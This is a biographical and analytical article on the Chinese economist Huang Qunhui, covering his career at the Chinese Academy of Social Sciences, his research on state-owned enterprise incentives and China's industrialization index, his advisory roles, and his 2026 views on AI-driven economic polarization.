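# Huang Qunhui: career and work of a Chinese industrial economist

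## Education, research posts and two directorships

Huang Qunhui (黄群慧, born 1966) is a Chinese economist who studies industry, business management and state-owned enterprises. He has worked since 1999 at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's research academy for the social sciences and humanities. He has directed two of its institutes, first the Institute of Industrial Economics and later the Institute of Economics. His research deals mainly with how far China has industrialized and how its state-owned enterprises should change. He also sits on a national committee that advises on manufacturing strategy. In 2026 the Chinese press described him as a research fellow at the Institute of Economics.

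Most public information about Huang's life comes from short profiles that universities, research bodies and booksellers publish to introduce him as a speaker or author. These profiles are decent evidence for his posts and dates, but they are meant to present him well, so they are poor evidence for how much his work matters. They also tend to draw on the same CV, so two profiles that agree may really be a single source.

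### CASS and how it runs its institutes

CASS was founded in May 1977 and has the rank of a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Wikipedia's *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*. The East is Read's *Li Yang's financial diagnosis of China's economy* explains that a vice president of CASS has the same rank as a vice minister. The academy produces scholarship, advises the government and answers to the Communist Party. In a notice about a July 2024 meeting, it described itself as "a political institution whose work is centred on scientific research", as quoted in The Guardian's *Top Chinese economist disappears after criticising Xi Jinping in private chat*, a news report about another economist at the academy.

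Each institute has a director, who is responsible for its research, and a secretary of its Party committee, who is responsible for political work and discipline. Sometimes one person holds both posts, as Xin Xiangyang did in 2024 at the academy's Institute of Marxism Studies. Marxism Research Network carries an unofficial English translation of that institute's chronicle for the year. According to the chronicle, an official from the academy's personnel bureau told the assembled staff on 4 February 2024 who their new vice dean was. The official spoke for the CASS Party Group, the Party body at the head of the academy. Appointments to an institute's leadership therefore come from above, and a scholar who wants to lead one needs a record in both administration and research, which Huang acquired.

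### From Hebei to the academy, 1991 to 2013

The fullest account of his early career is Jilin University's *黄群慧*, an undated Chinese profile from his years as director of the Institute of Industrial Economics. Huang comes from Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province. From July 1991 to September 1996 he taught at Hebei University of Economics and Business, where he headed the teaching and research section of the industrial economics department and became an associate professor and vice dean of the School of Market Economy. A year before he left, he was first author of a paper on incentives in state firms in *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究), a notable outlet for a teacher at a provincial university and a journal he later edited.

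Jilin University lists no post for the next three years, which Huang presumably spent on his doctorate. He completed it in July 1999 in the industrial economics department of the CASS graduate school. Alibris' *Qunhui Huang*, a bookseller's author note, describes the degree as a PhD in management. The two descriptions need not conflict, since one gives the department and the other the discipline, and Huang has always worked on both the management of firms and the economics of industry.

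He went straight from the graduate school to the Institute of Industrial Economics and stayed for seven and a half years, until January 2007. He rose from deputy head to head of a research office, then became assistant to the institute's director. He also reached the rank of research fellow (研究员), equivalent to a full professor at a university. Within months of arriving he published a second paper in *Economic Research Journal*, this time as sole author, and in 2000 he published a book on incentives for the managers of state firms.

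In January 2007 he moved into administration at the CASS bureau that manages the academy's research. His first post there was academic secretary, with the official rank of deputy bureau chief. He went on to run the office of the Academic Division of Economics, where he organized the division's work and assisted its director. The academic divisions are the academy's top scholarly tier. Only the most recognized scholars receive the title held by their members, which The East is Read translates as "Academician". Huang later became the bureau's acting deputy director and then its deputy director.

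He continued his research while working as an administrator. Of the twelve papers and books that Jilin University lists as his main works, three books and one paper appeared between 2007 and 2011. He co-wrote all three books and was second author of two, so the list doesn't show how much of this work he did himself.

In October 2011 he returned to the Institute of Industrial Economics as its Party secretary and deputy director, and two years later he became director. During those two years he was also a vice president of the Chinese Institute of Business Administration (中国企业管理研究会), a scholarly society, and the second-ranking member of its council.

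### Director of the Institute of Industrial Economics

Huang became director in November 2013, at the age of 46 or 47. Jilin University gives the same date for his appointments as editor-in-chief of *China Industrial Economics* (中国工业经济) and *Economic Management* (经济管理). English-language profiles translate the second journal's title in several ways, including "Economic Management Journal" and "Journal of Economics & Management".

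According to Tsinghua University's *黄群慧简介*, a profile from this period, Huang was also professor and head of the industrial economics department at the CASS graduate school, the department that had trained him. He chaired the council of the academy's research centre on small and medium-sized enterprises and was executive vice chair of its centre on corporate social responsibility. By the mid-2010s, he headed the institute, the department that taught its doctoral students and the two journals.

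The journal posts are probably the least visible of these to outsiders, but they matter a good deal to other economists. Chinese universities judge their staff largely by where they publish, and many sort journals into grades, with a small group of "authoritative" ones near the top. Shandong University counts *China Industrial Economics* among them. Its economics school announced on 24 June 2024 that a professor's team had published in this "authoritative journal", and made a similar announcement about another team on 21 August. Both items ran in the same news column as announcements of papers in the *Journal of Econometrics* and other leading international journals. Whoever edits such a journal influences which research topics get attention and, less directly, who gets promoted.

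### Director of the Institute of Economics

The profiles do not date Huang's move to his second institute, but they place it between August 2018 and May 2021. Shanghai Academy's *Huang Qunhui* (2018), an English career summary that went online on 15 August 2018, lists him as director of the Institute of Industrial Economics. 北京大学国家发展研究院's *国际经济学workshop:新发展阶段、新发展格局与中国经济发展* (2021), the announcement for a seminar he gave at Peking University on 27 May 2021, introduces him as director of the Institute of Economics.

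The May 2021 date is firm, but the August 2018 date is less certain. The Shanghai Academy text follows the CV on Jilin University's site almost post for post, even using the same phrase, "till now", for the directorship, and it may already have been out of date when it went online. Still, Huang most likely changed institutes between August 2018 and May 2021.

His new institute was the older of the two and had the broader remit. Its origins go back to a social survey department of 1929. It became the Institute of Economics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1953 and passed to CASS when the government created that academy in 1977. In July 2017 it had 141 staff.

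With this directorship, Huang again became editor-in-chief of two journals, *Economic Research Journal* and *Economic Perspectives* (经济学动态). Since the director edited two journals at both institutes, the editorships seem to go with the office, so they are weaker evidence of Huang's standing as an editor than if a board had chosen him from an open field. They are still influential posts. Chinese economists tend to name *Economic Research Journal* first when they list their best publications. When Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing got a new president on 2 November 2026, the journalist 岳 (2026), in *尹志超任首都经济贸易大学党委副书记、校长*, summed up the appointee's record as more than 150 papers in authoritative journals, naming *Economic Research Journal* first of two examples.

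By 2021 Huang had also risen to head the council of the Chinese Institute of Business Administration, and he held several seats on government expert committees. An author note from the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists the same directorship and editorships and one more committee seat, on measurement standards. The extra seat suggests that the note is later than the Peking University announcement, but the note is undated, so it doesn't show how long he remained director.

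### The end of the second directorship

By the summer of 2026 newspapers had stopped calling him director. A *National Business Daily* reporter interviewed him on 24 July at an event on manufacturing policy. The published interview, *对话黄群慧* (杨, 2026), introduced him as a research fellow at the Institute of Economics and a member of the manufacturing committee. The *Securities Times* also called him a research fellow there in *黄群慧：AI发展带来“三重极化”效应* (证券时报, 2026), its report on a speech he gave on 19 November.

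This evidence is indirect, because a director of a CASS institute is normally a research fellow too, and Peking University gave Huang both titles in 2021. But Chinese newspapers rarely leave out a speaker's highest office, and two of them, four months apart, did not call him director. He had very probably stepped down by July 2026. Neither newspaper mentioned an editorship, so it is unclear whether he still helped run the two journals.

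The change must therefore have taken place between May 2021 and July 2026. In September 2024 *The Guardian* cited a report in the Hong Kong newspaper *Sing Tao Daily* that the institute's director and secretary had lost their posts at the same time as a deputy director, Zhu Hengpeng. *Sing Tao Daily* reported that the director and secretary moved to other positions but Zhu did not. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the authorities had detained Zhu that April and put him under investigation over comments in a private chat group.

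The Guardian did not name the director or the secretary, give a reason for their removal or report any allegation against either. Its account does not establish that Huang was the director in question, because the last dated profile listing him in the post is more than three years older. If he was, the report would put the end of his directorship in 2024, but it would show nothing about his conduct. The profiles and press reports do not date or explain his departure or name his successor, but they show that he was still working at the institute in November 2026.

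### Prizes and state honours

Huang's honours are of two kinds: prizes for particular books and papers, and titles that the state confers on a person.

Huang's best-known prize is the Sun Yefang Prize in Economic Sciences, which he won in its twelfth round. It is named after a reform-minded economist who himself ran the Institute of Economics from the late 1950s. Huang also won two awards, for a monograph in the second round and a paper in the third, from the Jiang Yiwei fund, which rewards research on the reform and development of firms. Jilin University lists his selection for a national scheme for original books, and second- and third-class awards for outstanding research from CASS, his employer. The Zhang Peigang Prize for development economics is not on Jilin's list but appears in Peking University's 2021 announcement, so he probably won it after he became a director. Akademibokhandeln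 says he won it in the seventh round and uses the older spelling Pei-Kang Chang.

Huang's earliest state honour was the special government allowance, which the State Council pays to selected experts and which people in China treat as a distinction. His Jilin University and Shanghai Academy profiles date it to 2008, while his Tsinghua University profile dates it to 2009. The first two evidently share a CV, so their agreement is weak evidence for 2008. The government may have selected him in one year and started the payments in the next, but no profile gives this explanation. He was an administrator at the research bureau when he received it, whichever year is correct.

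In 2013, the year he became a director, the state admitted him to a national talent programme and named him a young and middle-aged expert "with outstanding contributions". The programme's Chinese name (百千万人才工程) refers to hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of talents. Shanghai Academy translates it as "Hundred-Thousand-Ten thousand Talents Project" and Peking University as "Millions of Talents Program", so one honour can look like two. By May 2021 he had two more such titles, one as a leading figure in philosophy and the social sciences under the separate Ten Thousand Talents Plan, and the other from a programme for people in culture and publicity.

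The publication totals in his profiles call for more caution than the prizes. Jilin University credits him with more than a hundred papers and more than twenty books. Tsinghua University later put the papers at over two hundred, including articles in newspapers such as the *People's Daily*, and its book count covered books he had only helped to write. By 2021 the figures had grown to more than three hundred papers and more than thirty books.

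## Research on state-owned firms and on China's industrialization

### Managers who do not own the firm

In his early research, Huang studied how to motivate the people who run state firms. Owners who run their own business have good reason to work hard and watch costs, because they keep the profit. A hired manager may prefer an easier job or a larger firm to higher profit, a problem economists call moral hazard. Zhu Dongping (1994), in *论社会主义市场经济下国有企业的改革思路*, argued that this had become the central issue for Chinese state firms. Reform had already given their managers control over almost every operating decision, so Zhu wanted the next round to concentrate on constraining them.

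State ownership makes it harder to supervise managers because the legal owner is the whole people. No single citizen gains enough from a better-run steelworks to monitor its manager, and the officials who do monitor him don't keep the profit. In 1995 Huang published a paper on the "incentive gap" (激励空缺 in the title) among the people who run state firms on the owners' behalf.

In his 2000 paper in *Economic Research Journal*, Huang treats control over the firm as an incentive in its own right. Control brings status, power over staff and budgets, and perks. A manager who values these things and could lose them has a reason to perform well, even on a modest salary and without shares. Competition strengthens this incentive because the owner has grounds to replace the manager if the firm falls behind its rivals.

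The argument depends on who can take control away from managers, and for what reasons. If officials appoint managers for loyalty or seniority, the managers' jobs don't depend on the firm's results. Some benefits of control, such as spending the firm's money on oneself, are also abuses that a good incentive should prevent.

So control needs support from other incentives, and Huang combined it with pay, reputation and competition. Jilin University, in its profile of him, calls the result a "four-in-one" mechanism and claims it had considerable influence among Chinese scholars. Each of the four can make up for weaknesses in the others. Pay ties a manager's income to results, but mostly to those that show up quickly. Reputation works over a longer period, because a manager who wants another good post has to care how the current one turns out. Competition helps the owner judge the other three,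 since rival firms' profits show whether poor results come from a bad market or bad management.

This works better for a state carmaker than for a power grid. The grid has no rivals to compare it with, and its profits may be low only because it keeps prices down, as the government wants. Jin Runkui and Li Lixin (2001), in *The Encouragement Model and Restraint Mechanism for the Enterprise Management*, had already concluded that neither annual salaries nor share schemes could suit every Chinese firm. They proposed different packages for different types of firm, including one that treated managers much like civil servants.

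### Sorting state firms by purpose

In a November 2013 paper in *China Industrial Economics*, Huang, as first author, extended this reasoning from managers' incentives to the whole firm. The paper proposed that the government sort state firms into classes, then reform and govern each class differently. Traditionally, every state firm had been expected to make money and serve society at once. A manager with two goals can always excuse failure at one by pointing to the other, which makes the firm's efficiency very hard to judge. Bao Weijie, in *新时代国有企业深化改革的三个基本问题*, considers solving this problem part of the real purpose of classification.

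Huang distinguished mainly between state firms that carry out public policy and those that trade for profit. In *Understanding China's Manufacturing Industry* (2022), he writes that very few still belong to the first group. The great majority, he says, have mixed ownership and market-style management and pursue profit as private firms do. He was rebutting an American trade investigation that treated purchases by state firms as acts of the Chinese government, so he had a reason to stress how commercial the firms are.

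A second paper from 2013, *中央企业在国家创新体系中的功能定位研究*, applies the idea to the large firms that answer to the central government. Huang wrote that these firms had money, skilled staff and policy support, but that critics thought them poorly motivated and inefficient for the resources they used. He wanted them to concentrate on major technologies that many other firms could build on. A central firm with that job needs to be judged by different criteria from one that only has to sell at a profit.

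The government adopted its own classification two years later, as part of the reform programme in *关于深化国有企业改革的指导意见* (the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, 2015). 甲斐成章 (2021) explains in *習時代の中国国有企業改革の制度デザイン* that the official scheme has a public-welfare class and two commercial classes. The second commercial class covers firms in fields vital to national security or the economy, and firms that carry out major state projects. The government is cautious about bringing private capital into these firms. For public-welfare firms, it counts even outsourcing services to private companies as a form of mixed ownership.

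Huang's scheme and the official one share the main dividing line and the principle that a firm's purpose should decide how the state governs it, but this does not prove that he influenced the policy. His article appeared in the same month as the Party plenum that opened this round of reform, so the plenum could hardly have drawn on the published version, though officials may have known his earlier work. Jin and Li had also recommended treating different firms differently twelve years before. Jilin University, which is usually generous in its claims, says only that his advice on supervising state-owned firms was of some use to decision-makers. He was probably one of several economists developing an idea that the government was also considering.

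There is some evidence that classification changed how firms behave. Zhu Tao and Tu Yuejun (2023), in *专业化功能定位与竞争类国有企业投资羊群行为*, used the reform as a natural experiment to study state firms in competitive industries. After the reform, these firms copied one another's investments less, and each unit of investment added more to their performance. This was mainly because the conflict between owners and managers was better controlled and managers had more room to use their abilities. The findings support the link between a clear purpose and good management, but the study tested the government's version of the policy, not Huang's.

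Zhang Huiming and Zhang Tao (2019), in *Deepening Reform of State Owned Enterprises*, think that dividing state firms into classes is not enough. They want the state to separate layers of authority too, from the ultimate owner of public capital down through the chain of companies that invest it. Huang had a similar idea by November 2015, when he told 刘丽靓 (2015), in *国企改革2.0*, that about 110 central firms should become 30 to 50 companies for investing and managing state capital. He called this the second great restructuring of the state sector. The first, from 1996, had mainly withdrawn the state from businesses, while the second should also add state capital where national goals required it.

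### How the industrialization index works

Huang's other main line of research measures how far China has industrialized. *China's Industrialization Process* (Huang 2018) starts from a textbook definition of industrialization, in which industry's shares of national income and the workforce grow and income per person rises. No single figure captures all of this, so Huang and his co-authors built a composite index. They published its first results in 2007 in a report on China's provinces from 1995 to 2005, with Huang as second author.

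The index has five indicators. Hao (2007), in *CASS*, a news report on the launch, lists them as:

- GDP per person
- the shares of agriculture, industry and services in output
- the weight of manufacturing within the production of goods
- the share of people who live in towns
- the distribution of jobs between agriculture, industry and services

Hao words the third indicator as "manufactured goods of all total consumer goods", which is probably a loose translation, since Huang's book calls it "industrial structure". For the fifth, the book specifically uses the share of people who work in agriculture.

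To score an indicator, the researchers compare it with benchmark values for each stage of industrialization. The benchmarks come from studies of countries that industrialized earlier, especially those by the economist Hollis Chenery. One common version puts the middle stage at an income of 2,720 to 5,440 dollars per person, in 2002 prices. A province with 4,080 dollars per person would be halfway through that stage. The researchers score the other indicators in the same way, weight each score by the indicator's importance, and add up the results. The total runs from 0, before industrialization, to 100, when it is complete.

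The published totals fit a scale with three equal bands: early stage up to about 33, middle stage up to about 66, and late stage above that. Take China's score for 2005, which was just over 50. It falls slightly past the midpoint of the middle band, and the academy did conclude that the country had entered the second half of the middle stage. The score for 2000 was 26, so China had gained about 4.8 points a year. At that pace it would have covered the remaining 50 points by about 2016. The report's headline forecast was 2021, which implies a slowdown to roughly three points a year. (One sentence in Hao's article gives 2010, evidently a slip, because the same sentence allows for another decade of development.)

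The weights matter because China's indicators do not move together. Su Rui, Zhu Guanghui and Wang Guogang (2017), in *中国区域经济社会发展阶段识别及协调性研究*, built a separate provincial index and found that the structure of output was ahead of employment, income and population measures. If output counts for 70 per cent of the total and employment for 30, a hypothetical province that scores 80 on output and 40 on employment would get 68, which is in the late stage. With the weights reversed, it would get 52, which is in the middle stage.

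Researchers have no neutral way to choose the weights. Zhen's *Evolution analysis of industrialization process in Inner Mongolia* combined a method based on expert judgement with one that derives weights from statistical patterns in the data. Both methods are defensible, but they can produce different weights. A score close to a boundary between stages, like China's in 2005, is therefore weak evidence of the exact stage. The choice of weights is much less likely to account for a gain of 24 points in five years, as long as the weights stayed the same.

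Another problem with the benchmarks is the assumption that China should follow the path of earlier industrializers. Li Xiaohua (2015), in *中国城镇化与工业化的协调关系研究*, compared China with Chenery's norms and found that its towns grew as income rose, in line with the general pattern. But the shares of people living in towns and working in non-farm jobs were below the norm for China's income. Such a gap counts as incomplete industrialization in the index, but it could also reflect conditions peculiar to China, such as the many migrants whom Li calls only half urbanized. Li co-authored a later edition of the index, so the team knew this problem well.

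### What the index found

The 2007 report gave these scores, as Hao relays them. The stage names follow the three equal bands.

| Area | Year | Score | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1995 | 18 | Early |
| China | 2000 | 26 | Early |
| China | 2005 | Just over 50 | Middle |
| Eastern region | 2005 | 78 | Late |
| Northeastern region | 2005 | 45 | Middle |
| Central region | 2005 | 30 | Early |
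| Western region | 2005 | 25 | Early |
| Yangtze River Delta | 2005 | 85 | Late |
| Pearl River Delta | 2005 | 80 | Late |
| Bohai Sea zone | 2005 | 70 | Late |

The regional scores are arguably more informative than the national one. Only the northeast was near the national score of 50, which suggests a country halfway through industrialization. The east was far ahead, and the west was roughly where the whole country had been in 2000. The gap between them was 53 points, or about eleven years of progress at the national pace of 2000 to 2005. Su and colleagues, using different indicators, also found the east well ahead between 2000 and 2015, so the ranking of regions doesn't depend on the details of Huang's index.

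Two months after the academy's report, the National Bureau of Statistics also placed China midway through industrialization, according to Xinhua's *NBS* (2007). The bureau may have been repeating the academy's finding, so its assessment adds little independent support.

Huang and his colleagues continued the series with editions including one in 2012 that covers 1995 to 2010 and one in 2015 on the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Both are listed in the references of Huang's *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of his book on industrialization. The index became less useful for the most advanced places, because it cannot rise once a place has finished industrializing. Shanghai and Beijing had reached that point by around 2000, and the researchers left both out of their ranking of provinces by speed. They calculated scores only every five years,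 so the dates when provinces changed stage are approximate.

By the time of the 2018 book, Huang placed China in the late stage of industrialization, a full stage beyond where it had been in 2005, but he did not yet consider the process complete. He placed it there again in *Understanding China's Manufacturing Industry*, whose opening chapter covers events up to September 2018.

### A large industrial country and a strong one

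The index grew out of a 2005 article in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), in which Huang and the CASS economist Chen Jiagui argued that China had changed from a large agricultural country into a large industrial one. They concluded that policies designed for an agricultural country would no longer fit and that the strategy for modernization had to change.

The figures in the 2007 report support much of this. Between 1978 and 2005, agriculture fell from 27.9 to 12.6 per cent of output and from 70.5 to 44.8 per cent of employment. Industry's share of output, calculated by subtracting agriculture and services from the total, hardly changed, going from 47.9 to 47.5 per cent, while services rose from 24.2 to 39.9 per cent. Industry's share of employment rose from about 17 to 24 per cent. China thus met two parts of Huang's definition, on jobs and income, but not the part about industry's share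 of output.

Part of the explanation is that the planned economy had already built a large industrial base before 1978, as Huang acknowledges in his 2018 book. After that, industrial output grew enormously while people moved out of farming slowly. Nearly 45 per cent of workers were still in agriculture in 2005, so the term "large industrial country" fitted China's output but not yet its workforce.

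The index also measures income and structure rather than size, so a small, rich country could score 100. Evidence of size has to come from production figures, and that evidence was strong by the time of Huang's later books. China became the world's largest manufacturer in 2010 and accounted for 24.5 per cent of global manufacturing value added in 2016.

Huang argued in a 2011 paper in *China Industrial Economics* that a large industrial country should aim to become a strong one. He developed the theme in a book of almost the same title, which Tsinghua University dates to 2013 and his own reference list to 2012. The index is a poor measure of this strength because a province can raise its score by moving farmers into factories that assemble imported parts, even if the factories use old equipment and each worker produces little.

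Huang answers this in his 2018 book by distinguishing the level of industrialization, which describes the structure of the whole economy, from the level of industrial modernization, which describes the quality of industry itself. He would measure the latter by labour productivity, technology and equipment, and the share of high-tech products in output. On this view, a country can score high on the index and still have low productivity.

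The reply is sound, but it also limits what readers should conclude from the index. When the academy studied modernization directly, in a survey of 15 key industries, it found that some spent about a tenth as much on research and development as their counterparts in developed countries. According to CNIPA's *Self-innovation Key for China's Industrial Modernization*, it expected even "preliminary" industrial modernization only around 2040. That is almost two decades after 2021, its forecast date for complete industrialization, so the 2021 date alone gives far too rosy a picture of Chinese industry.

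### The late stage and its risks

In his books on industrialization, Huang mostly considers what a country should do at the stage it has reached. A 2009 book, with Huang as first author, relates the stages to workplace safety. Peking University also lists *China's Industrial Economy in the Late Stage of Industrialization* (工业化后期的中国工业经济) among his main works. The title reflects the index's finding that China had reached the late stage, and in the last chapter of the 2018 book Huang sets out what he thinks follows from that finding.

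That chapter pairs eight trends of the late stage with eight risks. Growth slows, for example, and may turn into stagnation. Industry moves to more advanced products but may fall into a "technical upgrading trap". China moves towards the more profitable parts of global production, where it faces competition from both rich countries and cheaper producers. Huang recommends relying on innovation instead of ever more labour and capital, and replacing the race to catch up with growth that benefits more people. He was still making a version of this argument in July 2026, when he told *National Business Daily* that the export-led strategy had worked well for catching up but had made the next transition harder.

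One of the eight risks is premature deindustrialization, in which manufacturing shrinks as services grow, before the country is rich. Another weakness of the index is that it could miss this almost entirely. If workers leave farms for delivery jobs in the city, income and urbanization rise and agriculture's share of jobs falls, so the score goes up even when factories are closing. Only the indicator for industrial structure measures manufacturing directly, and it compares manufacturing with other goods, not with services.

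Lar and Taguchi (2023), in *Premature deindustrialization or reindustrialization*, use a more direct test for China's late-developing provinces. They ask whether these provinces have less manufacturing than earlier developers had at the same income. A composite score cannot show this, because it adds income and structure together.

In his 2018 book, Huang warns of a "hollowing-out of manufacturing" as services expand, and in his 2022 book he lists premature deindustrialization among the challenges for Chinese industry. However, he treats it as a policy matter and leaves the index as it is. A rising score in the late stage could therefore mean that China is completing its industrialization or that it is losing factories too soon, and separate figures on manufacturing are needed to determine which.

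## Advice on manufacturing strategy and views on AI

Huang has advised the government on industrial policy through official bodies and his books. By May 2021 he sat on the manufacturing advisory committee, the expert committee for the 14th Five-Year Plan, and the expert group of the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission. Peking University and Akademibokhandeln both list all three seats. His influence on these bodies is mostly undocumented, because public accounts describe their duties and meetings without crediting policies to individual members.

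### Three advisory seats

The manufacturing advisory committee grew out of "Made in China 2025", the ten-year plan that the State Council issued in May 2015. 新华社's *国务院印发《中国制造2025》* (2015) lists three goals for China: joining the manufacturing powers by 2025, reaching the middle of their ranks by 2035, and standing near the front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In June 2015 the government created a leading group of senior officials under Vice-Premier Ma Kai. According to the State Council's *Team to lead China to become manufacturing power* (2015), the group reviews and advances major plans and projects and coordinates the work of ministries and regions.

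The advisory committee held its first meeting two months later. Xinhua's *Vice-premier stresses consultative service for manufacturing* (2015) reports that Ma asked its members for advice on the sector's main problems, especially its bottlenecks and weak links. Members therefore advise on how to reach a goal that the government has already chosen. This role suits Huang, who had argued since 2011 that China should turn from a large industrial country into a strong one. His influence is hard to detect, however, because a policy he already agreed with might have been much the same without him. He was still a member in July 2026, so he has apparently held the seat for at least five years.

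The 14th Five-Year Plan covered 2021 to 2025. Five-year plans set the government's priorities, and all other official plans have to follow them. Under a 2025 draft of the Law on National Development Plans, the Party's Central Committee makes proposals and the State Council then organizes the drafting. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) dates the law's adoption to 12 March 2026, too late to govern the 14th Plan. Chinese governments had long followed the same order, however, so an expert who advises on the plan works within limits that the Party sets. The plan has now ended, so Huang most likely no longer holds this seat.

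The Anti-Monopoly Commission develops competition policy. Its name now also includes "Anti-Unfair Competition", according to Clifford Chance's *Antitrust Investigations in China* (2025). Its expert group consists of professors and retired officials from law, economics and related fields (Competition Policy International, 2018). In *Illuminating the Story of China's Anti-monopoly Law*, Ohlhausen (2013) described a group of 21 experts who advised the enforcement agencies on policy and law and analysed specific cases. Ohlhausen, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, had spoken at a forum the group hosted in Beijing.

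Huang may have left this group. MLex's *China's cabinet competition commission appoints 24 experts to advisory group* (2024) reported a major reshuffle in which several influential members joined or left, and the only dated record of his membership is from three years earlier. At the group's annual meeting in May 2025, the head of the market regulator told members to align their work with national development priorities, as Cheng (2025) reported in *China to prioritize unified national market, curbing unhealthy competition*.

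Advice on manufacturing strategy can conflict with advice on competition. In January 2013 twelve ministries called for firms in nine industries, including cars, steel and pharmaceuticals, to merge into fewer, larger ones. According to Ohlhausen, the three antitrust agencies of the time joined in that guidance. That summer the expert group's chairman, Zhang Qiong, acknowledged the tension between industrial policy and competition, and he considered competition necessary for sustainable development. Someone who advises on both has to decide when a national champion has become too powerful, a problem similar to Huang's later worry about AI companies.

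### From the "third industrial revolution" to common prosperity

Huang's interest in new manufacturing technology long predates the current AI boom. In January 2013, Huang and He Jun published a paper on "the third industrial revolution" and China's economic strategy. Oriprobe's *China Industrial Economics* (2013), a contents list for the journal issue, translates the subtitle as "Transformation of the Techno-Economic Paradigm". At the time, people used "third industrial revolution" for the spread of robots, 3D printing and other digital manufacturing, after the revolutions of steam and mass production.

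A techno-economic paradigm is the set of technologies and working methods that most firms in a period share. When mass production replaced craft workshops, firms needed new machines as well as different managers, suppliers, training and roads. Huang and He classed digital manufacturing as a change of this kind and concluded that China had to adjust its economic strategy. Supporting a few promising industries would not be enough, because the change would affect how most firms work. Such a change also threatens a country that has grown by assembling goods with cheap labour, because robots make cheap labour less of an advantage.

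This way of thinking is weak because a paradigm is much harder to recognize before it arrives. In 2013 nobody could know how fast factories would adopt the new machines. A government that expects a revolution can also justify almost any subsidy.

Huang returned to the subject in a later book, *The New Industrial Revolution: Theoretical Logic and Strategic Vision*. Its title, like the paper's, combines theory and strategy, but it omits the number. Numbering had become awkward because Germany's "Industry 4.0" programme had popularized the idea that much the same technologies were a fourth revolution.

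Huang's *Understanding China's Manufacturing Industry*, published in English in August 2022, is more practical. According to the publisher's description, it covers excess capacity, innovation, intelligent and green manufacturing, services that manufacturers provide, and the industrial base, meaning the basic parts, materials and processes that other industries depend on. Nearly all of these are among the nine tasks of "Made in China 2025". The book is best read as an account of official strategy by someone who broadly agrees with it.

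Excess capacity means that factories can make more than customers will buy at a profitable price. It hinders innovation because firms in an overcrowded industry cut prices and have little money left for research. A firm that develops a product its rivals can't copy can escape the price war. But official support for innovation can cause another glut if many local governments back the same industry.

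The trade dispute with the United States is the background to the whole book, including its defence of Chinese state firms. American officials objected to the state support behind "Made in China 2025". By the time the English edition appeared, Huang was on the committee the government had set up to help carry out the plan, so he was an interested party in the dispute.

*Road towards Common Prosperity*, which Huang wrote with his colleague Deng Quheng, extends his work from how China can make better goods, the subject of his manufacturing books, to who receives the income from those goods. "Common prosperity" is the Party's term for growth whose benefits reach the whole population. Akademibokhandeln describes Deng as a specialist in development and labour economics who has published in the *Review of Income and Wealth*. Most of what Huang said about AI in 2026 is also about how income is distributed.

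### K-shaped divergence and weak demand

In July 2026 Huang discussed the Chinese economy with a reporter from *National Business Daily*. Commentators had begun to speak of a K-shaped divergence, in which new industries grow while traditional ones decline.

The main statistics in *对话黄群慧：“K型分化”如何破题？* (杨, 2026) come from the interviewer's questions. In the first half of 2026, value added in high-tech manufacturing grew by 13.3 per cent from a year earlier, and new sources of growth contributed over 40 per cent of industrial growth. Total industrial value added grew by 5.4 per cent, but retail sales by only 1.3 per cent. Factories used 73.0 per cent of their capacity in the second quarter, the lowest rate since the same quarter of 2020.

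Huang attributed much of the upper arm to exports. Worldwide demand for AI had surged, and China, as a large manufacturer, supplied many of the goods. Industries that depend on Chinese consumers did less well. Producer prices had started to rise again, but he attributed this mainly to higher prices for imported oil and other raw materials, so he did not take the increase as a sign that households were spending more.

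Huang called the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand a long-term result of China's growth model. For decades the country had put production ahead of distribution and consumption and had invested in infrastructure and property. Falling property values were now making households feel poorer and spend less. He thought that government spending and easier credit could improve conditions but could not by themselves change what consumers and investors expected. He wanted to combine them with reform and more "investment in people".

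The interviewer's figures fit this account but don't prove it. Retail sales exclude most services, so they would understate spending if households were shifting from goods to services. Part of the weakness could also be a temporary effect of the property slump. Huang allows for this, since he says only that the problem is more than cyclical.

Later figures at least show that the gap persisted. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun report in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (2026) that in August high-tech manufacturing grew by 16.7 per cent from a year earlier and retail sales by 0.4 per cent. They also cite the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, a regional economic monitor, which found household consumption still weak and recommended shifting policy support towards public services, social security and targeted help with incomes.

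Huang's most urgent recommendation was to release a promised plan for raising urban and rural household incomes. He argued that people's spending depends largely on what they expect to earn, so the plan could improve expectations fairly directly, at least in the short term. But he also noted that the Party's 2024 plenum, the 2025 economic work conference and the 2026 government work report had all mentioned the plan. After these repeated promises, another announcement would probably do little unless it included money or firm commitments.

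For the industrial side of the problem, Huang wanted new technology to pass from the most advanced industries to the oldest. He distinguished three kinds of industry by how they innovate:

| Industries | Kind of innovation | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Future | Original breakthroughs, with no settled technical route | Small and medium-sized technology firms |
| Strategic emerging | Rapid spread and large-scale use of earlier breakthroughs | Industry leaders, firms that anchor supply chains, and fast-growing technology firms |
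| Traditional | Gradual digital, intelligent and green upgrading | Large manufacturers and the many small firms that supply them |

Policy has to differ accordingly. A start-up with an untested technology needs investors who can accept failure, while a steel mill needs equipment that works with what it already has. In March the government had named the first 16 cities for its new national demonstration zones for new industrialization, and Huang hoped the zones would build links between these groups. AI would then gradually reach traditional industries and bring the two arms of the K together.

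The industry ministry's experience suggests that this will be slow. In October 2026 it published more than a thousand promising industrial uses of AI across 20 sectors. But an official at a state research academy said in 央广网's *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026) that nearly half of the country's AI applications were still at the pilot stage. Experts there also said that firms were copying one another's projects and struggling to apply a success from one factory in another.

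### Triple polarization

Huang had already warned in July that AI might cause "a new type of market failure" if it kept developing as it had, and said that it should be directed towards creating productive jobs. He developed the warning in a speech at an investment conference on 19 November 2026. According to the *Securities Times*, he said that the greatest challenge of AI was to build an industrial system that was both advanced and inclusive. He described AI's effect around the world as a "triple polarization":

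- Between firms, a few "superstar" companies take most of the profits, data and market share.
- Between capital and labour, the share of income that goes to workers keeps falling. Owners of data and technology claim part of the profits, which crowds out labour income.
- Between workers, digital technology replaces people with operational skills, such as running machines, and incomes move further apart.

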